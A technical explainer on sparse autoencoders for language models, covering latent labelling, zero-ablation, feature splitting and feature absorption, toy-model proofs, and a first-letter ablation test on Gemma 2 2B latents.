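# When ablating one sparse autoencoder latent fails: feature absorption, feature splitting and incomplete labels

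## Background: latents, their labels and what ablation tests

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Each activation is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and the autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of a few parts, called latents, from a large set. Researchers give latents short labels, such as "starts with S" or "Arabic script", based on the inputs that switch them on. They can check a label by ablation, which means switching the latent off while the language model runs and seeing whether the behaviour that the label describes goes away. Sometimes the behaviour stays, because narrower latents carry the same information on some inputs.

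*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger autoencoder divide up what one broad latent covers in a smaller one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named feature absorption, in which a latent that seems to track a broad concept fails to activate on some cases of it and a narrower latent activates instead.

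### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of activations for every token. Single neurons are hard to interpret. In a small one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions.

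It does so in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the model's activation at one token. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias and applies σ, a function that sets low values to zero. In the simplest version σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The result, f, has one entry per latent, and nearly all of them are zero. A latent fires when its entry is above zero. The decoder then builds â, an approximation of a, by adding up the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by the matching entry of f, plus a fixed bias. If latent 12 has the value 3, latent 700 has the value 0.5 and the rest are silent, then â is three times column 12, plus half of column 700, plus the bias. (Some versions, such as the one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use, subtract the decoder bias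 from a before encoding. The argument about ablation is the same either way.)

Each latent has two vectors. Its row of the encoder determines when it fires, and its column of the decoder, called the decoder direction, is what it adds to the reconstruction. Many problems with labels arise because training doesn't force these two vectors to match.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write in its standard form as

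loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps the number of active latents low. It is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ that sets the penalty's strength. Researchers usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. In an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, about 59 latents fire on a typical token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a design called TopK, in which the encoder keeps only the k largest entries. This lets the researcher set L0 directly.

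Neither term of the loss refers to concepts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent per input could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still offer no insight into the model. Researchers can investigate whether a latent means anything only after training.

Real autoencoders also leave an error term, e = a − â, which is the part of the activation that no latent accounts for. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that this term held between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations for its autoencoders, which were trained on a 70-million-parameter model.

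The word "feature" has two senses in this literature, which causes a good deal of confusion. Much of the early work, including Bricken and colleagues' paper, uses it for the autoencoder's hidden unit. Chanin and colleagues call the hidden unit a latent and use "feature" for a property that the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not track. Anyone can list an autoencoder's latents, but it takes experiments to find out which features a model has and whether a given latent tracks one of them.

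### How a latent gets its label

The oldest way to label a latent is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly, often from a public site such as Neuronpedia, which hosts a page of examples for each latent, and write down what they have in common. Automatic labelling uses a language model in a similar way. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, the model reads a range of activating texts and proposes a description. It then predicts, from the description alone, which of a fresh set of texts will activate the latent, and the accuracy of those predictions is the label's score. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to describe sets of tokens. The labelling model receives 30 tokens inside the set and 30 outside it, matched for length and frequency, and returns a rule of at most 20 words, such as "starts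 with b", or reports no clear pattern.

A labelled latent can be treated as a classifier for the concept its label names, and its quality measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on real cases of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the latent fires. Suppose a text contains 200 tokens that start with S, and a latent labelled "starts with S" fires on 150 tokens, 144 of which start with S. Its precision is 144/150, or 0.96, and its recall is 144/200, or 0.72. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.82. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) uses "specificity" for precision and "sensitivity" for recall.

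Bricken and colleagues' "Arabic script" latent fired mostly on Arabic script but missed some of it. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. In the sampled texts, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. Another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

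A list of texts that strongly activate a latent cannot show which similar texts fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often such failures occur. For each latent, they had a language model write ten new texts similar to the activating ones, then counted how many made the latent fire. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on automatic interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. These figures may underestimate the problem, because the new texts imitated examples that already activated the latent.

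A broader test gave a much worse result. Anthropic's researchers had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of ordinary text for relevance to concepts they had earlier used as latent labels, such as brain science and transit infrastructure. The latents with those labels mostly did not fire, even on highly rated snippets. The "brain sciences" latent, for instance, did not fire anywhere in a passage on axon growth in the central nervous system. The researchers called the work preliminary, and part of the mismatch must come from labels that were loose to begin with. Still, they advised treating a latent's activations as related to a concept rather than as fully representing it.

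Some papers swap the meanings of precision and recall. Gao and colleagues evaluate the description instead of the latent. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains, precision then means the share of tokens matching the description that activate the latent, and recall means the share of activations that the description covers. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but has the description "stop". The description covers every firing, so recall is high, but it also matches other uses of "stop", so precision is poor. When the latent is treated as the classifier, the same overly broad description gives high precision and poor recall.

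### Probes

Measuring a latent's recall requires a list of the concept's cases that doesn't depend on the latent. For first letters, we can make this list from the spelling of words. But spelling doesn't show whether the model's activation at a given word contains information about its first letter. If it doesn't, the latent's failure to activate on that word isn't a miss.

Researchers check this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a known property. To test for "starts with S", they fit a logistic regression that separates the activations at S-words from those at all other words. Its weight vector is the probe direction, which they can compare with the latents' directions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients. Applied to an autoencoder's latents, a probe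 with k = 1 measures how well the best single latent detects words that start with L. A probe with k = 2 might do better by combining a latent for lower-case "l" with one for capital "L".

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To show that, an experimenter has to change the activations and measure the effect on the model's output.

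### Switching a latent off

Zero-ablation is the standard intervention. The experimenter runs the model up to the chosen layer, encodes the activation and sets one latent's entry in f to zero. The experimenter then decodes, adds the error term back, replaces the original activation with the result and runs the remaining layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) both use this procedure.

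The arithmetic is short. Write f_j for the activation of latent j and d_j for its decoder direction. Before the ablation, a = W_dec f + b_dec + e, by the definition of the error term. Afterwards the bias and the error are the same, and only one entry of f has changed. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

a′ − a = −f_j d_j

With the error term included, ablating a latent subtracts exactly the latent's activation times its decoder direction from the model's activation. Without the error term, the measurement would mix the effect of the edit with any damage from the imperfect reconstruction, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

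The ablation effect is the value of a chosen output measure with the latent set to zero minus its value in the ordinary run. For the prompt "The teachers", Marks and colleagues use the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the measure. A negative effect means that the latent had been supporting the behaviour.

If the latent is inactive on an input, f_j is zero, so f_j d_j is zero and a′ equals a. The ablated run is then the same computation as the ordinary run, and the effect is exactly zero, whatever the decoder direction and whether or not the model is using the concept. Because the ablation removed nothing, the unchanged output is not evidence that the concept is unimportant on that input or that the latent is irrelevant on others.

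Ablating a latent leaves the model's activations unchanged only if the latent is inactive at every token position the experimenter edits. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the edit as a sum over token positions, and a latent that is inactive at the last token of a prompt may well have fired earlier. Averaging over prompts can also mislead, because it can include prompts where the latent never fired. If a latent fires on 80 prompts out of 100 and ablating it lowers the output measure by 2 on each of those, the mean effect is −1.6. That looks like a slightly weaker effect on every prompt, but the ablation changed nothing on 20 of them.

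Zero-ablation also removes only the ablated latent's own contribution. If a second latent's decoder direction lies partly along the ablated latent's, the second latent's contribution stays in the activation. Directional ablation is more drastic and deletes everything in the activation along a chosen direction, whether or not any latent fired.

### Three claims in one label

A reader may take the label "starts with S" to mean that the latent fires on every word that starts with S, that whenever it fires it writes the direction later layers use as "starts with S", or that no other latent holds the same information. A latent can satisfy one of these conditions and fail the others.

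Ablation tests the direction claim most directly, and only on inputs where the latent fires. If zeroing the latent on those inputs damages spelling but not unrelated behaviour, that is good evidence that the model was using what the latent wrote. The activating examples behind a label cannot replace this test. Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which a statistical method based on activations had ranked the relevant latents. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this prompt after the fact as an illustration, but the wider results are consistent with it. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, predictions from a linear probe had the correct sign for a single latent's ablation effect in only 17–35% of the cases where the effect was nonzero.

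Coverage can be measured without ablation, by recording the latent's activation on each case of the concept and counting the zeros. The zeros are harder to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is absent, since a more specialised latent may be carrying it. But a zero doesn't prove that another latent is carrying it either. In the sparser ReLU autoencoders that *A Geometric View* examines, the letter latents fired on only 9–70% of their letter's tokens, and no other latent had absorbed the ones they missed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) also reports that TopK latents which look interpretable on their strongest examples may stop firing when the text is reworded without changing its meaning.

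Ablating a single latent is least suited to testing the claim that the latent is the only carrier of the information. If the behaviour survives on an input where the latent fired, another route may be carrying the information, or the model may never have relied on this latent's direction. The result alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable even when the model uses it.

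According to Karvonen and colleagues, zeroing latents removes a concept's influence completely only when the researcher has found all the latents that represent it. They call a set of latents complete if it captures the whole concept, and isolated if it is distinct from the sets that encode other concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that zeroing selected sets of latents together lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. It adds that these drops do not show that every latent in a set is necessary.

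## How a general latent loses some of its cases

### Splitting and absorption

A latent can miss part of a concept because a second latent covers that part. Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. In the layer-0 autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents align with a probe for words that start with L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", such as the "li" in "Søli". Latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L", as in "LIFT" and "Louise".

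This is feature splitting, and each of the two latents covers a recognisable part of the feature. A k-sparse probe shows the split. For the letter L, going from the best single latent to the best two raised the F1 score by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. The letter N, which had not split, showed no such jump. Splitting need not be a problem for interpretation, since both L latents are easy to find and a researcher may sometimes prefer the finer division. Its effect on ablation is also predictable, since zeroing latent 7112 alone should not affect capitalised words, and a tester who has seen both latents' examples knows to zero both.

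Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent labelled "starts with S" fires on most S-words but not on a few, and the label doesn't indicate which ones. A narrower latent fires on those words instead. It is usually a token-aligned latent, which fires on variants of a single word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction as well as a component specific to the word. The reconstruction therefore still includes the first letter, but this information comes from a latent labelled "short". Absorption can also affect a concept that has already split, so both L latents may fail to fire on an L-word that has its own latent.

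*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* distinguishes splitting from absorption by treating each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In splitting, the broad latent's set is roughly the union of several narrower sets that barely overlap. In absorption, one concept lies inside another, as "short" lies inside "starts with S", and the latent for the larger concept doesn't fire on part of the smaller one. Because this definition considers only where latents fire, it counts any such miss, even when no other latent supplies the missing direction. Chanin and colleagues also require that a narrower latent carry the general direction when the general latent doesn't fire. Ablation experiments need this stricter definition because zeroing the general latent leaves the narrower latent's contribution in place.

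### Four features in fifty dimensions

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so when a latent fails to fire, it's hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the autoencoder or something odd in the model. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features. Their four features were perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of the training examples and the other three in 5% each, and each example was the sum of the features present in it. They then trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these examples, using the standard penalty on the sum of the latents' activations.

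When the four features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. Each latent fired on exactly one feature, and its decoder direction matched that feature's direction.

They then changed one of the rare features so that it appeared only when the common feature was also present, though still in 5% of examples. This made the common feature a parent and the rare one its child, just as "starts with S" is a parent of "short". The parent's latent still had exactly the parent direction as its decoder direction, but it now fired only when the parent was present without the child. The child's latent fired whenever the child was present, and its decoder direction was now the sum of the parent and child directions. The latents for the two independent features still matched one feature each.

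The small scale of the experiment rules out a shortage of latents and overlap between features as explanations. The autoencoder had as many latents as there were features, and the four feature directions fit at right angles in 50 dimensions. Only the dependence of one feature on another changed between the two runs.

Absorption is possible because a latent's encoder row can differ from its decoder direction. The general latent's encoder row has gained a negative component along the child feature's direction. The latent fires when the parent feature appears alone, but when the child is also present, the negative component cancels the parent's contribution and the ReLU outputs zero. A single linear detector can therefore fire on "parent and not child" while its decoder still writes the plain parent direction.

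### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss rewards this arrangement. Write f₁ for the parent's direction and f₂ for the child's. (In the formulas of the previous section f stood for latent activations; here those are z₁ and z₂.) The proof considers two latents whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

latent 1: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

latent 2: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

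At δ = 0 each latent handles its own feature. At δ = 1 absorption is complete.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If the input is f₁ alone, latent 1 has the activation 1 and latent 2 has 0, so the decoder returns f₁. If the input is f₁ + f₂, latent 1 has the activation 1 − δ and latent 2 has 1, and the decoder returns

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

Latent 2 adds to the reconstruction whatever latent 1 no longer adds. An input with neither feature gives zero, and f₂ never occurs alone, because the child feature implies the parent.

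The sparsity cost does depend on δ. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that the parent appears without the child. The activations add up to 2 − δ in the first case and 1 in the second, so the expected cost is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Raising δ lowers the unweighted sparsity penalty at a rate of p₁₁. With the toy model's frequencies, p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption (δ = 0) to 0.25 with full absorption (δ = 1). The reconstruction term is the same for every δ, so within this family of weights the loss is lowest at δ = 1 for any positive penalty coefficient.

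Raising δ still reduces the total activation on f₁ + f₂ if every decoder direction must have length 1. Without that constraint, latent 2's decoder direction grows from length 1 to length √2 as δ rises, and a longer decoder direction allows a smaller activation. With the constraint, latent 2 needs an activation of √(1 + δ²), so the total on f₁ + f₂ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41. This reduction is roughly two fifths smaller than the reduction without the constraint.

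The proof assumes that the features are at right angles and always appear at the same strength, that the child never appears without the parent, and that the autoencoder has no biases. It also compares only this one family of weights. Within the family, more absorption means a lower loss, but the proof doesn't establish whether training moves through these weights towards more absorption, or whether a quite different set of weights would have an even lower loss. Later experiments and proofs relax several of these assumptions.

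### What ablation removes

The same model shows what an ablation would do. Zeroing a latent subtracts its activation times its decoder direction. On the input f₁ + f₂,

zeroing latent 1 leaves f₁ + f₂ − (1 − δ)f₁ = δf₁ + f₂

zeroing latent 2 leaves f₁ + f₂ − (f₂ + δf₁) = (1 − δ)f₁

Without absorption, each ablation deletes one feature and spares the other, as a tester would expect from the labels. With full absorption, zeroing the "starts with S" latent on "short" changes nothing, and zeroing the "short" latent deletes both the word's own feature and its first-letter feature. If the model then misspells the word, the tester can't tell from that result alone which loss was responsible. Zeroing latents can't remove the parent feature (the first letter) and keep the child (the word), because the only active latent writes both. Removing only the parent requires editing its direction directly,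 whichever latent wrote it.

As with the average over prompts in the previous section, an average over inputs hides much of this. With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, the parent is present in a quarter of all examples. At δ = 1, zeroing latent 1 removes the whole of the parent direction in four fifths of those cases and none of it in the remaining fifth, an average of 80%. (These percentages refer to how much of the direction the edit removes. The change in the model's output may be larger or smaller, because later layers need not respond in proportion.)

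Partial absorption (0 < δ < 1) is harder to detect than full absorption, which lowers latent 1's recall to 0.8. For any δ below 1, latent 1 still fires on every case of the parent, so its recall, which ignores firing strength, stays at 1.0. At δ = 0.9, zeroing latent 1 when the child is present removes only a tenth of the parent direction, but the average over all the parent's cases is 82%, which hides the failure.

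Extending these weights to several children suggests why single-word latents are such good absorbers. Suppose a second child, f₃, has also completely absorbed the parent, and both children are present at once. Latent 1 doesn't fire, but both children's latents add f₁ to the reconstruction, so it contains the parent twice, which raises the loss. Single-word latents avoid this error because a token can't be both "short" and "snake". The cases the general latent misses therefore add up across words. If ten words each made up 3% of the S-tokens in a text and each had its own absorbing latent, the general latent would not fire on 30% of the S-tokens.

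### Partial absorption

Feature strengths in a real model presumably vary across inputs. Chanin and colleagues simulated this by giving the parent's magnitude a variance of 0.1 while keeping the other features' magnitudes fixed. The absorption pattern remained in the weights, but the general latent was no longer always fully inactive when the child was present. The first four columns below show their sample values, and the last shows how much of the parent direction zeroing the general latent would remove.

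| Parent's strength | Child's strength | General latent | Child's latent | Removed by zeroing the general latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | all of it |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.22 of 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 0.12 of 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 | nothing |

This is called partial absorption. The general latent still fires on the child's cases, but weakly, and the child's latent supplies the rest. The numbers closely match the algebra of the proof. In the second and third rows, subtracting the general latent's activation from the parent's strength leaves 0.78, so the child's latent contributes a fixed 0.78 of the parent and the general latent adds the remainder. When the parent's strength is only 0.75, the fixed amount is slightly too much. Correcting it would require a negative activation from the general latent, which the ReLU doesn't allow,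 so that latent stays at zero. The value 1.27 also matches what a decoder direction of length 1 would require, since √(1 + 0.78²) is 1.27.

Chanin and colleagues explain the pattern as a compromise. A latent that writes parent and child together can only write them in a fixed ratio. When the true ratio varies, a weak activation of the general latent can correct the difference with a lower training loss than two fully separate latents would give. A tester can therefore see the general latent fire strongly, weakly or not at all on inputs that fit its label equally well, depending on how strongly the model represents the parent.

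A general latent can also lose activation to a child's latent when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, every feature had a strength of 1, and the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general latent activated at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present, while the child's latent activated at 1.05. The child's latent supplied about a third of the parent, less than half as much as in the previous experiment.

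The amount is smaller because of the exceptions. When the child appeared without the parent, its latent still fired, at 0.95, and so added about 0.30 of the absent parent to the reconstruction. This increases the reconstruction error, which limits how much absorption is worthwhile. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an earlier post on these experiments, accordingly reports that absorption under imperfect co-occurrence depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. These cases also complicate ablation, because zeroing the child's latent on such an input, with the error term added back, subtracts about 0.30 of the parent from an activation that contained none. The edited activation then has a small negative component along the parent's direction instead of none.

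### Other autoencoder designs

The proof concerns a penalty on the sum of activations, which TopK autoencoders don't use. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch top-k autoencoder, a variant that keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so each input uses k latents on average. They set k = 2 and used twelve features at right angles to each other. (One caption gives k as 12, but that would impose no sparsity on twelve features.) Ten of the features appeared independently, each with a probability of 0.15. The other two were a parent, with a probability of 0.4, and a child that appeared in 60% of the parent's cases and never without it. The latents for the parent and child again showed a clear absorption pattern.

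The ten independent features contribute an average of 1.5 active features per input, the parent 0.4 and the child 0.24, for a total of 2.14. This exceeds the budget of 2, so an autoencoder with one latent per feature would have to drop some active features. If the child's latent also represents the parent, the pair needs one slot instead of two whenever both are present, and the average falls to 1.90, which is within the budget. Absorption therefore improves the reconstruction here, whereas under the older penalty it reduced the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Partial absorption is also less useful under a budget, because a weakly active latent still takes up a whole slot.

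Two design changes prevented absorption in toy settings. One ties the encoder to the decoder, so that each latent detects and writes along the same vector. In the proof's family of weights, latent 1 detects along f₁ − δf₂ and writes along f₁, and these are the same vector only if δ is zero. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the toy-model post, reports that tied autoencoders seemed to solve the problem in the toy model.

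The other is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested groups of latents. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and so does each larger group that contains it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares this design with a standard autoencoder on a toy tree of parent and child features. The standard autoencoder's decoder directions mixed parents with their children, while the Matryoshka version's matched the true features one to one, and its parent latents stayed active regardless of which children were present. The nesting is a plausible reason for this. If a parent's latent in the smallest group failed to activate on some of its cases, that group would have no child latent to supply the missing direction, and its reconstruction would be worse.

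### When features overlap

One limit of the proof is that it compares only weights of a chosen form. For two features, a stronger result removes this restriction. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a theorem about a nested pair of features that uses the best possible activations for each input instead of an encoder's output. The best of all dictionaries then has one direction along the parent and one along the sum of parent and child, scaled to length 1. The proof reaches this same arrangement at δ = 1.

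The question is open when there are many features. Because of superposition, the feature directions in a language model can't all be at right angles. Levine (2026) states the general problem in *Math for AI safety*: given how much the directions overlap and how often the features appear together, when does every best solution recover the true directions, and when does it merge some of them?

Plascencia tested trained autoencoders in this harder setting, using an experiment specified in Levine's research agenda. The data had 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions. The features were grouped into 128 pairs, and a chosen fraction of the pairs had a parent and a child. When no pairs were nested in this way, about eight features were present at a time. Across 200 training runs, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that met the criterion for a merged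 pair. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result.

The autoencoders in this experiment had failed in a more basic way than absorption. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but typical features had no latent that closely matched them, and the share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times too high. This happened even with no nested pairs. Absorption requires a general latent that tracks its feature most of the time, and these autoencoders had few latents that tracked any feature. The experiment therefore doesn't show that overlapping features are safe from absorption, though it does weaken any argument that infers what a trained autoencoder will contain directly from the best solution of its loss. Gemma Scope's autoencoders can't be in quite the same state, at least for spelling, because for most letters one or two of their latents match the probe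 clearly better than the rest.

### A different event with the same name

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a formula for when absorption becomes worthwhile, but they use the word for something else. They consider a family such as fruit, with the children apple, banana and pear. Each child's direction is a shared parent direction v plus a part of its own, αrᵢ, where all the rᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to v. If k children are present, the activation is

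x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

An autoencoder that pays a price of λ for each active latent can represent this in two simple ways. It can fire one latent for each child, which reconstructs x exactly and costs λk. Or it can fire a single latent along v with the activation k. This costs only λ but loses the children's own parts, for a squared error of α²k. Setting the two totals equal gives the threshold

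λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

for k of at least 2. Above it, the single shared latent is cheaper. With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 for two active children and about 0.31 for five, so the shared latent becomes attractive sooner when more of the family is present.

In a numerical check, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. This is limited evidence, because the check compared the same two losses that define the formula. Trained TopK autoencoders are a better test, and they came within one unit of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, but their prediction required −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to the sizes of the word families and devised another measure, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on families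 they had not used to develop it.

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for something close to the reverse of the event in the toy models. In their case only the parent's latent fires and the children's latents disappear, whereas in the work of Chanin and colleagues the child's latent fires and the parent's falls silent. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction themselves and state that their theorem doesn't predict latents that skip part of their concept. An ablation would distinguish the two cases. Zeroing the single fruit latent, with the error term added back, removes kv, and with it all of the shared direction, leaving only the children's own parts. The formula for λ_c therefore can't be used to predict when zeroing a general latent will leave its direction in place.

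## Ablating one latent, token by token: the first-letter test

If the toy models are right, zeroing a general latent will change nothing on inputs where a narrower latent writes the general latent's direction instead. Testing this in a real language model requires a concept with a known list of cases and a behaviour that depends on that concept. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words. It is easy to check whether "short" starts with S, but a language model receives the word as a single token rather than as letters. It can name the first letter only if it learned that fact in training and represents it somewhere in its activations.

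### The prompt and the edited position

Gemma 2 2B is a base model, trained only to continue text, so the prompt has to include examples of the task. Each completed line follows the template "{word} has the first letter:" and ends with a capital letter. In one sample prompt, two completed lines give T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", and the last line is "dog has the first letter:", which the model should continue with D. All the test words are single tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space.

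Ablation can only damage an ability the model already has, so Chanin and colleagues first checked that the model could name first letters. With ten completed examples in the prompt, it did so accurately for tokens of every length, although it was less accurate at spelling out longer words. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still uses the same template, with up to ten examples, but measures how much each latent writes along a probe direction instead of ablating it.

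The experimenter applies the autoencoder at the token "dog", not at the colon where the model gives its answer. The activation comes from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. The experimenter trains a linear probe for each letter on activations from the same position, using 80% of the words, and runs all the tests on the remaining 20%. The experimenter adds the error term back, as in standard zero-ablation.

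A tester who checks the wrong position can easily conclude that a latent is inactive when it fired elsewhere in the prompt. Guo and colleagues found 548 latent-task pairs in which zeroing the latent had a non-negligible effect. In 213 of them (39%), the latent never fired at the final position of the prompt, so its whole effect came from earlier tokens. In the first-letter test, a latent labelled "starts with S" has missed a word only if it doesn't fire at the word itself, regardless of whether it fires at the colon.

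### Choosing the general latent

The tester has to choose which of the autoencoder's thousands of latents to label "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues compared each latent's encoder row with the probe direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept the latent with the highest similarity for each letter, giving 26 general latents.

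They also tried 1-sparse probing, training the probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero and picking the latent with the largest positive weight. The results were nearly identical, so they kept cosine similarity, which is simpler and takes less compute. The encoder row suits this step because the step concerns when a latent fires. Predicting what an ablation removes requires a separate comparison with the decoder direction.

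None of the chosen latents classified as well as the probe. They tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0.

The latent in the main example is number 6510 in the Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3, which has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59. Its F1 score for words that start with S is 0.81. The label "starts with S" came from the comparison with the probe, and a tester might not have found it otherwise. The automatic label on Neuronpedia is "references to specific theories or methods in a scientific context", so someone who relied on it would have had no reason to run a spelling test. But the same page lists the ten output tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most, and all ten start with S, including "SPS", "SRA" and "Snyder".

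### The loop and the output measure

The experimenter records an output measure in an ordinary run, zeroes one latent at the word's token, records the measure again, then restores the latent and repeats this with the next one.

Only the latents that fire on the word need testing, since zeroing an inactive one changes nothing. At this L0, a typical token needs about 59 runs instead of 16,384. The documentation for the paper's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes the routine as ablating each latent that fires on a prompt.

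The output measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Chanin and colleagues take the logit of the correct capital letter and subtract the mean logit of the 25 wrong ones:

m = g(correct) − (1/25) × (sum of g over the 25 wrong letters)

An ablation that makes the model less confident in the correct letter lowers m, so its effect is negative. The text of Chanin and colleagues' paper uses the same convention, but the pseudocode in the appendix subtracts in the opposite order, so anyone reusing that pseudocode should check the sign.

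They also consider a variant that subtracts only the largest wrong logit:

m_max = g(correct) − (largest g among the wrong letters)

This variant is positive exactly when the correct letter beats every other letter, so it shows whether the model's choice of letter has changed. The mean version can miss such a change. Suppose the logit for S is 20, the wrong letters average 10, and the highest of them is T at 14. If an ablation raises T to 22 and changes no other logit, the model now prefers T to S. m_max falls from 6 to −2, but the mean version falls only from 10 to 9.68, because the rise of 8 is averaged over the 25 wrong letters.

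The variant misses changes to wrong letters that stay below the highest one. If an ablation raises all the wrong letters except T by 3 and none of them overtakes T, m_max stays at 6 while the mean version drops by 2.88. Neither version registers a change if all 26 logits fall by the same amount, even if the model then stops answering with a capital letter. A careful tester would therefore also check the model's top prediction.

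The choice between the two made little difference. Chanin and colleagues computed an absorption rate for layers 0 to 3 with each, and the curves had nearly the same shape, though the mean version gave slightly lower estimates.

### The word "short"

Latent 6510 doesn't fire on some words that the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Chanin and colleagues show a sample prompt with a series of S-words. The latent fires on all of them except the token "short" (with a leading space), where latent 1085, the token-aligned latent for "short", fires instead.

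If a latent's decoder direction has length 1, the amount it writes along a probe direction is its activation multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two directions. For the "starts with S" probe, latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, which must therefore be around 0.6. From the cosine alone, latent 1085 doesn't look like it carries spelling information, but the amount it writes also depends on how strongly it fires.

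Chanin and colleagues write that latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 on the "short" token. This can't be literally true, because latent 6510 doesn't activate on that token. The comparison only makes sense if it uses latent 6510's activation on words where it does fire. Taking that activation as 1 gives the following approximate values.

| Latent and word | Activation | Cosine with the probe direction | Amount written along the probe direction |
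|---|---|---|---|
| 6510 on other S-words | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6510 on "short" | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1085 on "short" | 5 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

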